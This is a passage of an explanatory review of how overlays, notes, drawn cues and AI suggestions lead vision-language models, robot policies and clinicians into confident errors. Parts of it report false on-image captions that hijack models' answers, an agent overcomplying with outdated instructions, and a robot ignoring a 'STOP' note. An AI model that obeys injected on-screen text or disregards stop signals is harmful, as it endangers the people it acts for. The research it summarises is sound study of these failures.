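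Notes can still improve how an agent works. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt with the file, compared with 3.67 without it.

These studies show agents following notes faithfully without benefiting from them, but they do not show that the notes cause confident errors. Neither study measured the agents' confidence, and their averages could hide individual outcomes that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Both used existing or generated files without adding outdated instructions. An agent that obeys a file this readily might also obey a build command that became outdated months ago, which would be the same overcompliance that made working servers unreachable.

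## Numbered boxes drawn on web pages

Summaries, notes and search results reach an agent as text. An agent that operates websites usually receives a screenshot as well, and developers can draw an aid straight onto it. The best-known aid of this kind is the set-of-mark overlay, which researchers introduced in 2023 and first showed to work on photographs. On a web page it works like this:

1. Software finds the elements a user can click or type into, such as buttons, links and text boxes.
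2. It draws a box around each one on the screenshot and puts a number beside the box.
3. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, looks at the marked screenshot and chooses an action.
4. The model answers with a number, for example "click 17".
5. The software looks up element 17 and clicks it.

Numbered boxes let the model choose an element by its number instead of giving a position in pixels, where a small error could put the click on a neighbouring button. The browser already has each element's exact position, so the model only has to recognise the right element and read its number. This works only if the software has boxed that element and the model reads the number that belongs to it.

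### The right plan and the wrong box

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, found that both conditions often failed. Their agent, SeeAct, used GPT-4V, which was the strongest public vision-language model at the time. It handled each step in two stages. GPT-4V first looked at the unmarked screenshot and described its next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a rental site. The agent then had to match that description to an element of the page.

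The researchers compared several ways of matching GPT-4V's descriptions to elements on the page. With numbered boxes or a text list, a smaller model first picked the 50 likeliest elements, and GPT-4V chose among them in groups of 17. In another version, software searched the page for an element with the wording and type GPT-4V had described. In the last, people read GPT-4V's descriptions and picked the elements they described.

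A step counted as a success if both the element and the operation (click, type or select) were right. The table gives the success rates in per cent, on 30 tasks from each of three test sets:

| Matching method | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software search | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| Numbered boxes | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Text list | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| People | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

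The last row shows that GPT-4V usually identified the right action. With boxes, the agent's success rate was 38 to 51 percentage points lower than in that row because it acted on the wrong element. These losses are not strictly negative flips, because Zheng and colleagues did not test GPT-4V without any aid. CogAgent, a different model that gave pixel positions directly, succeeded on only 13.4% to 17.6% of steps, so working without boxes was not an easy alternative at the time.

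The researchers sampled 100 cases in which GPT-4V had described the right action and then chosen the wrong box. In 54 of them, the target had no box or no number. The prompt's instructions were to answer "NA" in that situation and not to make up a number, but GPT-4V described the element as marked and gave a number anyway. In the other 46, GPT-4V found the element inside its box but linked the box to the wrong number, often that of a neighbouring box.

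The invented numbers are the clearer confident errors. If the agent had abstained by answering "NA", the software could have shown it another group of elements. An invented number doesn't signal a problem to the software, and if it belongs to some other element, the agent clicks that element instead.

The test's design probably made missing target boxes common. If GPT-4V saw each group of 17 elements in a separate image, as the method description suggests, at least two of the three images had no box for the target. The sample also contains only errors, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4V correctly answered "NA".

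The boxes seem to have interfered with the matching more than with the planning. GPT-4V's step success was 22.3% when it planned from the marked screenshot and 24.3% when it planned from the clean one.

GPT-4V also had trouble with the text list when a page had several identical "Schedule" buttons. Their entries looked the same, and it tended to choose the first one that fitted. Boxes should help here because they show where each button is.

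### Calendars and spreadsheets

Another GPT-4V agent from the same period did much better with boxes. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) drew a black box around almost every interactive element and also gave the model each element's text. On 643 tasks from 15 live websites, the agent succeeded 59.1% of the time, compared with 40.1% for a version that read only a text description of each page. The gap was especially wide on two travel sites, where success rose from 2.3% with text only to 43.2% on Booking and from 7.1% to 59.5% on Google Flights. Only the version with boxes saw screenshots, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the boxes.

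Travel sites depend on calendars, and the model sometimes mistook the numbers on them for labels. An agent trying to select 14 June might answer "14", and the software would then click whichever element had that label. The model also confused elements that were close together.

He et al. attributed 24.8% of the failures in a sample of 300 tasks to visual grounding problems. That category also includes misread phonetic symbols and page changes the model missed, so label mistakes account for a smaller share.

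Such mistakes can go unnoticed. If an agent types a city into the wrong text box, the browser accepts the text without reporting an error, and the agent continues as if it had filled in the right one. The researchers list this among the cases in which an agent returns a wrong answer that looks correct.

Whether boxes help also depends on the screen and the model. On 910 web tasks with many images, GPT-4V succeeded 15.1% of the time with a screenshot and a text description of the page's elements, and 16.4% with numbered boxes. On 369 tasks in a desktop operating system, the same change lowered its success from 12.2% to 11.8%, a difference of one or two tasks.

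GPT-4o's result on the desktop tasks is more worrying. Its score fell from 11.2% to 4.6% with boxes, a net loss of about 24 tasks, and was slightly below the 5.0% it scored with the bare screenshot. Yet on the web tasks, GPT-4o did better with boxes than GPT-4V did. The method may suit desktop programs badly because every visible cell in a spreadsheet gets its own number and some actions need an exact point inside an element.

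### Pointing without numbers

Models in 2024 needed help because most of them could barely locate elements on a screen. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test that uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software. A click counts as correct if it lands inside the requested element. GPT-4o was correct 0.8% of the time alone and 39.5% when a program called OmniParser V2 first detected the elements for it.

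Newer models do far better unaided. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 57.4% and GPT-5.5 74.8%. Small icons remain harder than elements with text. GPT-5.5 scored 63.4% on icons and 81.8% on text elements.

This progress increases the damage a bad overlay could do. An aid can cause negative flips only where the model would otherwise be right, which was 0.8% of the test for GPT-4o and is three quarters of it for GPT-5.5.

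Several recent systems use models that output screen positions instead of box numbers. In *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), models receive a screenshot and a plan and return a single click point. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) uses the same web dataset as SeeAct, but its agents predict a box around the target themselves. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) turns video tutorials into example runs for agents, and its method also uses a model that returns a box in pixels. Numbered overlays are therefore probably less common in research than before, though commercial agents may still use them.

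The prompt in the last of these systems also requires the model to state its confidence and whether the target is visible at all, which gives it an explicit way to abstain, much like SeeAct's "NA". It is less clear how often current models abstain when they should, because tests of pointing tend to assume that the target exists. One of the five benchmarks that Fu and colleagues use includes 54 examples with no target on the screen, but their scoring excludes them.

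Fu and colleagues' own method, GUI-Lens, also uses software to detect elements, and lists the text and components it finds with their positions. The model uses the list as a guide to choose a part of the screen to enlarge, and may repeat this several times before it proposes a click. It can click anywhere, including on something the software missed. With numbered boxes, the model has no correct box to choose if the software missed its target. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with a toolbar button that a set-of-mark overlay left out.

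GUI-Lens does draw one kind of mark. Before it clicks, the software marks the proposed point on the image, and the model accepts or rejects it. This is a sensible use of an overlay because the mark poses a question about a single place, although the same model proposes the click and judges it, so it may approve its own mistakes. The method as a whole raised accuracy for every model tested:

| | Unaided | With GUI-Lens |
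|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.5% | 69.5% |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 45.9% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.4% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 87.9% |

These averages could hide negative flips, as another aid in the same comparison shows. AdaZoom-GUI, an earlier zooming method, barely changed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's overall accuracy, which went from 26.6% to 27.5%. But accuracy on text elements in scientific software fell from 56.9% to 44.4%. The method must have caused negative flips on at least an eighth of those items, and gains elsewhere offset them in the overall figure.

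### Colour, size and position

The design of the marks can affect an agent's performance as much as many changes of model do. Zheng and colleagues tried several designs for SeeAct. With labels at the bottom left of each box, numbers gave a step success rate of 24.3% and single letters 17.2%. Moving the numbers to the bottom centre lowered the rate to 21.8%. In a study by He and colleagues, black boxes worked better than boxes in several colours.

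Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) studied the question more systematically in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, with nine models and 16 marker styles. Their tasks used photographs instead of web pages. In one, the model had to say which of two marked points was closer to the camera. In the other, it had to find the point in a second image that matched a marked point in the first. The default marker was a small red circle with its label above, and the other styles changed the colour, shape, size or label.

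Accuracy on the same questions varied by up to 21%. Every model had at least one style that made a statistically significant difference, and no style was best or worst for all of them. In the depth task, marker size and label position generally mattered more than marker colour or shape.

The effects can differ between models. On an older, small set of depth questions, replacing the circle with a square cut the accuracy of the open-weight model InternVL3-8B from 76.5% to 63.5% and moved it from fourth place to eighth. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 77.6% to 84.7%. The percentages fit a test of only 85 questions, so InternVL3-8B got 11 fewer questions right, and some of that drop may be chance. The effects were typically smaller on the larger set of depth questions that Feng and colleagues built.

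The marks in these tasks are part of the question because they identify the points to compare, so the experiment can't show what a model would have got right without them. It does show that changing a mark's style can turn right answers into wrong ones, even when the mark points to the same place. A developer who redesigns an overlay, or uses it with a new model, can't assume that the old test results still hold. Barely visible changes in image compression also changed the models' ranking on the depth questions, and many agents work from compressed screenshots.

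### What the text says and what it hides

An overlay can mislead in at least two ways. It can cover something the model needs to see, or it can contain text that the model takes as information. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, separated the two by drawing boxes of the same shape on ordinary images and changing only what was inside them. Their main tests used Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, on multiple-choice questions:

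| Contents of the box | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.3% |
| Random characters | 6.4% |
| "Answer is X", naming an option | 19.2% |

Covering part of the image changed few answers, and adding meaningless characters changed slightly more. Most of the effect came from the meaning of the text.

The calendar error probably belongs in the same category. A small label hides little of a calendar, but a label that reads "14" beside a grid of dates can be mistaken for a date. Letters would avoid this confusion, but they worked worse than numbers in SeeAct, so switching to them may add other errors. Nobody has run the equivalent of the empty-box test in these web studies, so this explanation is a guess.

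When Qwen3-VL-2B had answered correctly and the overlay named a wrong option, it nevertheless changed its answer only 10.7% of the time. Across 10,430 trials, 685 right answers became wrong and 881 wrong answers became right, so the overlays raised accuracy by about two percentage points. This rise comes from the experiment's design. The overlay never named the option the model had already chosen, so when the model was wrong, some overlays named the right answer.

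Larger models were no more robust. The overlay changed 27.0% of answers from the 4-billion-parameter version of the same model. It changed 31.6% of answers from Gemma 3 12B and 20.3% from Gemma 3 4B. These figures count every changed answer, including changes from one wrong option to another.

False text on video had a much stronger effect. Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Hijacks Vision*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write captions that contradicted what a video showed, then placed them on every frame. In one video, a person opens a refrigerator twice and the caption gives the number as three. Each question had four options, so a model that guessed at random would score 25%. The table gives accuracy with the false captions, for videos from three existing collections:

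| | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2% | 42.6% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8% | 28.4% | 12.1% |

These scores include questions that the models would have missed without a caption, so they are not flip rates. But confusion alone can't easily explain 12.1% accuracy, which is half of what guessing would score. Qwen3-VL-8B must often have chosen the option that the caption supported.

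This is hard to reconcile with the small model that kept nearly nine in ten of its right answers. The difference is likely partly because "Answer is B" only asserts an answer, while a caption describes an event and can resemble evidence. A model may also be less certain about what a video shows. Neither study tested these explanations. Qi and colleagues wrote their captions to mislead, but a model might not be able to distinguish them from accidental errors in subtitles or automatic captions.

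Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step about the video raised its accuracy on the LLaVA-Video clips only from 27.8% to 29.5%. The researchers then built a version that processes the on-screen text and the scene separately and compares the two. It scored 77.1% on those clips, but its training examples came from the same collection. On the other two collections it scored 42.6% and 52.7%, well above the original model but still wrong about half the time.

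## Arrows, traces and masks drawn in a robot's camera view

Robot designers also add drawings to the images a model receives. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup in the bowl" and the robot's current joint positions, and produces a short series of movements. The robot carries them out, the cameras take new pictures, and the model produces the next series. Developers make many VLAs by further training vision-language models on recordings of robots doing tasks.

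In normal use a VLA produces only movements, so it can't state its confidence or say that something is missing. Its confident errors are therefore wrong movements, and it can make them even when no aid is added to its camera view. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model trained to pick up a salad dressing reached for the usual spot even when the dressing was no longer in the scene.

### Why designers mark the image

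Current VLAs don't follow written corrections reliably, so Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) draw the corrections instead in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*. A flat arrow can't show depth, so they use colour: red for forward or backward, green for left or right, and blue for up or down. A crosshair marks the right target, and a prohibition sign means the gripper should stop. They trained a vision-language model to watch a robot and draw these symbols when something goes wrong, which improved performance in real-robot tests by an average of 22.2%.

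Words also fail when several objects fit the same description. Lee, Mo and Han (2026), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, wanted a robot to fetch one person's cup from among similar ones. Their method works like this:

1. The user supplies about five photographs of the cup.
2. A detector finds every cup in the camera image.
3. Each photograph votes for the cup it most resembles, and the software picks the cup with the most votes.
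4. The software tints that cup red and changes "my cup" in the instruction to "the red cup".
5. A tracker keeps the tint (the mask) on the cup as the robot moves.

On a real robot arm, with two lookalikes beside each target, the model π0.5 pointed to the right object in 30% of trials without the mask and 80% with it. Its success rate at picking up and placing the object rose from 18.8% to 58.8%.

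### Masks on the wrong object

The mask sometimes lands on a lookalike. With several cameras, the software chooses an object separately in each view, so one camera image may show a red tint on the user's cup while another shows it on a different cup. Lee and colleagues sorted the failed episodes by cause. The last column multiplies the two before it:

| Test | Cameras | Episodes that failed | Failures with a wrong or inconsistent mask | Share of all episodes |
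|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Robot, simulated | 1 | 37.6% | 13.1% (wrong) | 4.9% |
| WidowX, simulated | 1 | 16.6% | 21.4% (wrong) | 3.6% |
| Franka, simulated | 3 | 38.4% | 59.2% (inconsistent) | 22.7% |
| SO-101, real | 3 | 31.9% | 50.9% (inconsistent) | 16.2% |

In the remaining failures, the mask was right but the robot made a mistake carrying out the task. With one camera, a wrong mask often stayed on the same lookalike for the whole episode, and the robot went for that object just as it would have for the right one.

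Most of these failures are probably not negative flips. Without a mask, the real robot succeeded in about a quarter of trials overall. If it would also have succeeded in a quarter of the episodes with inconsistent masks, about 4% of all episodes were negative flips, while the mask raised average success by over 40 points. This estimate is rough because Lee and colleagues did not compare the same episodes with and without the mask.

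They argue that these errors are easy to diagnose, because the system checks whether the detector found any candidates and passes on the unmarked image if it didn't. But that check doesn't help if the user's cup is missing and another cup is on the table. The voting rule has no minimum score, so it would still choose the closest match, as a simple retriever does.

A correct mask can also do harm. Lee and colleagues tested the tint without changing the instruction, so the object was red in the image but still called "my cup" in the instruction. On the four WidowX tasks, success was 5.2%, compared with an average of 22.5% with no aid and 83.5% with both the tint and the new wording. The tint alone must therefore have caused negative flips in at least 17% of episodes. Perhaps a tinted object looks less like anything in the model's training data, and the instruction doesn't explain the colour.

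Success also varied with the type of mark. On the same tasks, with the wording changed to match each mark, the robot succeeded 65.8% of the time with a fully opaque mask, 47.2% with a box, 36.8% with a numbered marker and 28.5% with an arrow showing a path. An opaque mask hides details that the robot needs for a good grip. An arrow is a poor way to tell identical-looking objects apart, but this result is weak evidence of how well arrows show a route, their usual purpose.

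### Paths that ignore the obstacle

Wu, Kumar and Berenson (2026), in *Topology-Informed Visual Prompting For Vision Language Action Policies*, tested routes drawn by PEEK, an existing aid. PEEK uses a vision-language model to predict a path for the gripper and to black out the parts of the image that seem irrelevant. The table compares success without any aid and with PEEK, for two VLAs:

| Task | π0 | π0.5 |
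|---|---|---|
| Pulling a rope, simulated | 70% → 54% | 52% → 50% |
| Threading a cable through a loop, simulated | 49% → 13% | 47% → 20% |
| Lifting a box out of a rack, simulated | 31% → 57% | 45% → 66% |
| Lifting a box out of a rack, real | 20% → 3% | not tested |

In the cable task, PEEK blacked out the loop that the cable had to pass through. In the box task, it hid the rack's posts, and on the real robot its path went straight to the box's handle although the arm had to go around a post first. Wu and colleagues conclude that an aid should keep visible both the object the robot is handling and whatever limits the robot's movement.

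This explanation fits the cable results better than the box results. PEEK also hid the posts in simulation, yet success there rose by more than 20 points. On the real robot, the fall from 20% to 3% is a drop from six successes in 30 trials to one. Wu and colleagues adapted their own path-drawing model to the real setting, but not PEEK's. They also trained a separate VLA for each condition, so the results show differences in average success between models, not changes in a single model's outcomes.

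Their own aid draws an arrow on the complete image. A vision-language model first judges whether the arm or cable is on the right side of the obstacle, then predicts the route. Success reached 71% and 77% on cable threading and 60% on the real box, though some of that gain may come from extra training demonstrations. The judgment about the side was wrong for about a quarter of new cable positions. The system repeats this judgment after every ten movements, so it can correct an error that a single drawing made at the start would have kept. In some real trials, an arrow that had pointed straight at the handle changed to a route around the post.

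### When the cue and the instruction disagree

The largest test of drawn cues is by Qian, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-VIFO*. It builds on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The researchers made 1,347 cue instances for 40 of these tasks, in eight families: text, geometric symbols such as arrows, ghost images of an object's future path, pictures of the task, hand gestures, signs, highlights, and machine-readable codes. They tested seven VLAs in four ways:

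- **Understanding:** the model answers four multiple-choice questions about the cue.
- **Permission:** the instruction is to follow the visual cue, and only the cue shows what the task is.
- **Conflict:** the instruction names one task and the cue shows another.
- **No instruction:** the model receives the cue and no text.

The table gives the results in per cent. The last column shows how often the model completed the instructed task, first with no cue and then with a conflicting one:

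| | All four questions right | Followed cue with permission | Completed cue's task, no instruction | Completed instructed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.1 | 0.0 | 59.8 | 97.1 → 90.7 |
| π0.5 | 1.2 | 55.5 | 49.7 | 96.9 → 94.6 |
| MolmoAct2 | 16.6 | 33.5 | 35.6 | 97.2 → 95.4 |
| Action-Sketcher | 1.9 | 61.2 | 60.1 | 96.9 → 83.6 |
| InstructVLA | 17.6 | 50.9 | 32.2 | 95.8 → 93.0 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 11.5 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 98.9 → 92.7 |
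| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 8.4 | 40.6 | 32.4 | 98.7 → 88.9 |

How well a model understood a cue did not predict how often it followed the cue. MolmoAct2 answered all four questions correctly far more often than Action-Sketcher but followed cues about half as often, possibly because training on movements can weaken a model's ability to answer questions. A model that scores poorly on the questions may therefore still be able to use the cue.

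When a cue conflicted with the instruction, no model ever completed the task the cue showed. Qian and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect how poorly the models follow cues in general. Success at the instructed task was also 1.8 to 13.3 points lower with a conflicting cue than with no cue. If the two success rates cover the same mix of tasks, the conflicting cues made robots fail at some tasks they could otherwise do.

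Ignoring a cue can also be unsafe. In a small test on a real arm, π0.5 kept stacking cups as instructed while a note reading "STOP" was in view. The benchmark counts this as correct because the note had no authority over the instruction, but a person who had put the note there for a good reason would consider it a mistake.

The researchers also built six scenes that each offered a safe task and a hazardous one, involving dangers such as fire or electric shock. They tested only MolmoAct2 on these scenes, with text and geometric cues. When permitted to follow cues, the model completed the hazardous task in 13.3% of episodes. When the instruction named the safe task, the model never completed the hazardous one, but it completed the safe one only 46.2% of the time. The scenes were evidently difficult for it, so the 13.3% may reflect its limited skill as much as any caution.

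### Cue or habit?

Qian and colleagues conclude from the tests without an instruction that cues alone can set a robot in motion in 32.2% to 60.1% of cases. The 60.1% figure is doubtful because Action-Sketcher's results for the eight cue families average 55.1%. A bigger problem is the lack of reported runs in which the robot received neither a cue nor an instruction, since a robot that has practised one task in a scene may repeat it whatever is drawn on the image. They acknowledge that familiar scenes may explain some of the behaviour.

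Other researchers have run that missing control on two of the seven models. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave them empty or gibberish instructions, and Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave them empty ones. LIBERO has four suites of tasks. In Object and Spatial, the arrangement of the scene gives the task away. In Goal, one scene serves ten different tasks, and Long has tasks with more steps. These are the success rates in per cent, with no cue:

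| | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Xie and Alanwar | 97–100 | 61–64 | 10–13 | not tested |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Grant and colleagues | 96 | 58 | 12 | not tested |
| π0.5, Xie and Alanwar | 62–72 | 76–79 | 7–12 | not tested |
| π0.5, Grant and colleagues | 31.6 | 55.0 | 5.8 | 56.6 |

So OpenVLA-OFT completes more than half of the tasks in three suites without any instruction or cue, close to the 59.8% that Qian and colleagues measured with cues. Its result on Long could raise or lower the average. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without any language still completed 86.0% of the Long tasks. But *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenVLA-OFT did much worse on Long without the instruction. It reports no such drop on Goal, which conflicts with both later studies.

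For π0.5, the four results from Grant and colleagues average 37%, compared with 49.7% with cues, so the cues would explain about 12 points. Using the higher figures from Xie and Alanwar for the first three suites raises the average to about 53%, which is more than the result with cues. Neither comparison is exact, because the studies may have used different versions of the model and weighted the tasks differently. Still, habit could explain most of the apparent cue following in these two models.

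Habit can't explain all of the results, because OpenVLA-OFT completed 83.1% of tasks with highlights and 3.3% with geometric symbols, although both families cover all 40 tasks. A model that ignored the drawings would score about the same with each. The highlights probably helped, since the averages in the table would be below 70% even with a perfect score on Long. The geometric symbols seem to have disrupted movements that the model would otherwise have made from habit.

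OpenVLA-OFT's 0.0% with permission to follow cues is harder to explain. A model that repeats a familiar task whatever the instruction should also repeat it when told to follow the cue, and Xie and Alanwar found that even gibberish instructions hardly affected it on the Object suite. Something in the wording or set-up must have stopped the model from repeating the task, but the published results don't show what.

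The same habits cast doubt on the conflict test. When Xie and Alanwar kept an Object scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object in it, OpenVLA-OFT did the scene's usual task in at least 97% of episodes and the instructed one in at most 1%. In the conflict test it completed 90.7% of the instructed tasks, so the instructions there probably named each scene's usual task. If so, a cue had to overcome both the instruction and the habit.

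Training a model on marked images doesn't guarantee that it will use the marks. Xie and Alanwar painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image from the Goal suite, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. When the instruction was unreadable, the model completed the task indicated by the square in only 7–8% of runs, compared with 3–6% for a model trained without squares. During training, the instruction was enough to identify the task, so the model never learned what the colours meant.

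## Wrong suggestions shown to clinicians

Doctors also work from images that software has marked, and researchers have closely studied how wrong marks or suggestions affect their decisions. Most of this work concerns automation bias, the same tendency that led medical students to trust faulty prescribing alerts. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and later documented it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026).

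Medicine suits such experiments because many past cases have known answers. For example, a biopsy or several years of follow-up shows whether a patient had cancer. Researchers can therefore give a doctor correct advice on some cases and wrong advice on others, and count the errors. In a few experiments, the same doctor also reads the same cases without advice, which is necessary for finding negative flips.

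### Suggested categories for mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that guides the next steps in care. With each image came a suggested category and a heatmap, which the radiologists believed to be the work of a new AI system. The system was simulated. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category:

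| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two figures for inexperienced readers add up to almost exactly 100%. Readers who accepted about four in five suggestions, right or wrong, would produce this pattern. The true acceptance rate may be lower, because a reader can reject a wrong category and choose another wrong one.

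The radiologists never read the mammograms without advice, so these are not negative flip rates. The 60-point gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 50% alone, harm and help would each account for about half of the gap, but if they would have scored 70%, harm would account for most of it.

The 10 correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before it made a mistake, which probably made them follow it more often. This could limit how far the result applies elsewhere, although a good system in a real clinic also builds trust by being right for long stretches. The effect of starting with correct suggestions may also be small. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, describes an experiment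 in which the order of correct and incorrect suggestions did not change how readily physicians accepted later ones.

The other feature is the error rate of 30%, which Sánchez notes is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. It does not directly inflate the 19.8% or the 45.5%, since both cover only the cases with wrong advice. It may even have made the radiologists more careful, because a mistake every three or four cases gave them many chances to notice that the system was unreliable. But it makes the average over all 40 cases a misleading estimate of harm in practice, where wrong suggestions are rarer. The radiologists may also have tried less hard than usual, because no patient's care depended on the readings.

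A study from Milan found a weaker effect. Readers followed deliberately wrong AI advice in around a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a real AI product. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they examined the same 60 with the software's marks, which outlined suspicious regions and scored each from 10 to 100.

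The researchers deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. For 14 cancers that it missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% (10 cancers) without the software to 39% (five or six) with it. There must therefore have been many negative flips. These are omission errors, since the software gave no warning.

The readers correctly cleared 21% of the mammograms from 14 healthy women that the software had wrongly marked when reading alone, and 39% when using the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example that may explain this surprising improvement. One normal mammogram had three false marks, two with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged something on it when reading alone, but only two did so with the marks. A low score may have reassured them about a region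 that already worried them.

The order of the rounds could also explain both results. Every reader did the unaided round first, and by the second round they may have become more reluctant to call women back for reasons unrelated to the software. They would then have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. Better detection of the 26 cancers that the software marked would count against this explanation.

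The readers also fixed their gaze slightly less often with the software when they read the cases with missed cancers, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane attributes the missed cancers to this drop. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may have looked at the right place and dismissed what they saw because the software had not marked it.

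Marks can also shift attention helpfully. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. But looking less at the rest of the breast would make them more likely to miss a cancer that the software had not marked.

The benefits appear to outweigh such losses in at least one screening programme. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. The rate of these cancers is an independent check on the readings, because a cancer that both the software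 and the readers missed can still cause symptoms later.

Older software also marked mammograms, with larger marks for more suspicious findings. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) found in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* that readers wanted to recall 11.5% of healthy women with at least one large mark and 4.6% of those with only small marks. Tissue that looks suspicious to software may also look suspicious to a person, so this difference does not show that the size of the marks misled anyone.

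### Heart tracings with a printed diagnosis

Most machines that record an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, also suggest a diagnosis. *The role of computerized diagnostic proposals* tested 30 doctors in specialist training, half of them in cardiology, on 100 tracings. The doctors read the tracings with no suggestion, with one suggestion that was wrong half the time, and with four suggestions. A single suggestion raised accuracy when it was correct and lowered it when it was wrong. Showing four suggestions also raised accuracy.

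Similar errors have affected patients' care. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined Swedish primary care records for 988 patients whom a computer had reported as having one of these two irregular heart rhythms. The computer was wrong about 89 of them, and doctors left 36 of those errors uncorrected. Twelve patients received unnecessary anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause bleeding. The records can't show how many of the 36 errors the doctors would have made without the computer, though it seems unlikely they would have made all of them.

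### Wrong advice from a language model

Language models give fluent advice, which may make errors harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

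The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases on which both groups received good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the gap in correct first-choice diagnoses on those was about 29 percentage points. Physicians could choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group did. The effect on those who read the wrong advice was therefore probably even larger.

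The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate errors that the advice caused from errors that good advice would have prevented. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that had a no-AI baseline. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

The trial also had no untrained group for comparison. Physicians who had taken a course were still misled by wrong advice, but the course may have made them less susceptible to it.

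### Confidence in an autism decision

Few of these experiments show how clinicians' confidence changes. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians and trainees whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each participant read four real case histories, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis.

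Accuracy was 62.5% when the software's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong, but only 10 decisions involved a wrong suggestion, and the difference was not significant. Accuracy without the software was 66.7%, so even correct suggestions brought no visible benefit.

On a scale from 0 to 2, mean confidence was 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without it. Leroy and colleagues call this rise significant in their discussion, but its p-value was .058, just above the usual threshold of .05. They also treated all 84 decisions as independent, although each person made four. Confidence averaged 1.31 when the software was right and 1.40 when it was wrong, so the participants gave no sign of noticing its errors. With so few decisions, this is only a hint that wrong suggestions can produce confident errors.

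The researchers mistakenly left a sentence in one case history stating that the child had autism. The software wrongly suggested no autism, and only two of the six people who saw that suggestion chose the right answer. But only three of six chose it without the software, so most of the errors probably occurred because readers overlooked the sentence.

### Experience as protection

Experience seems to help, but not enough to rely on. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, of whom there were only five, resisted wrong suggestions more often than the others but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to accept a category that was too high, which would tend to mean unnecessary follow-up for healthy women.

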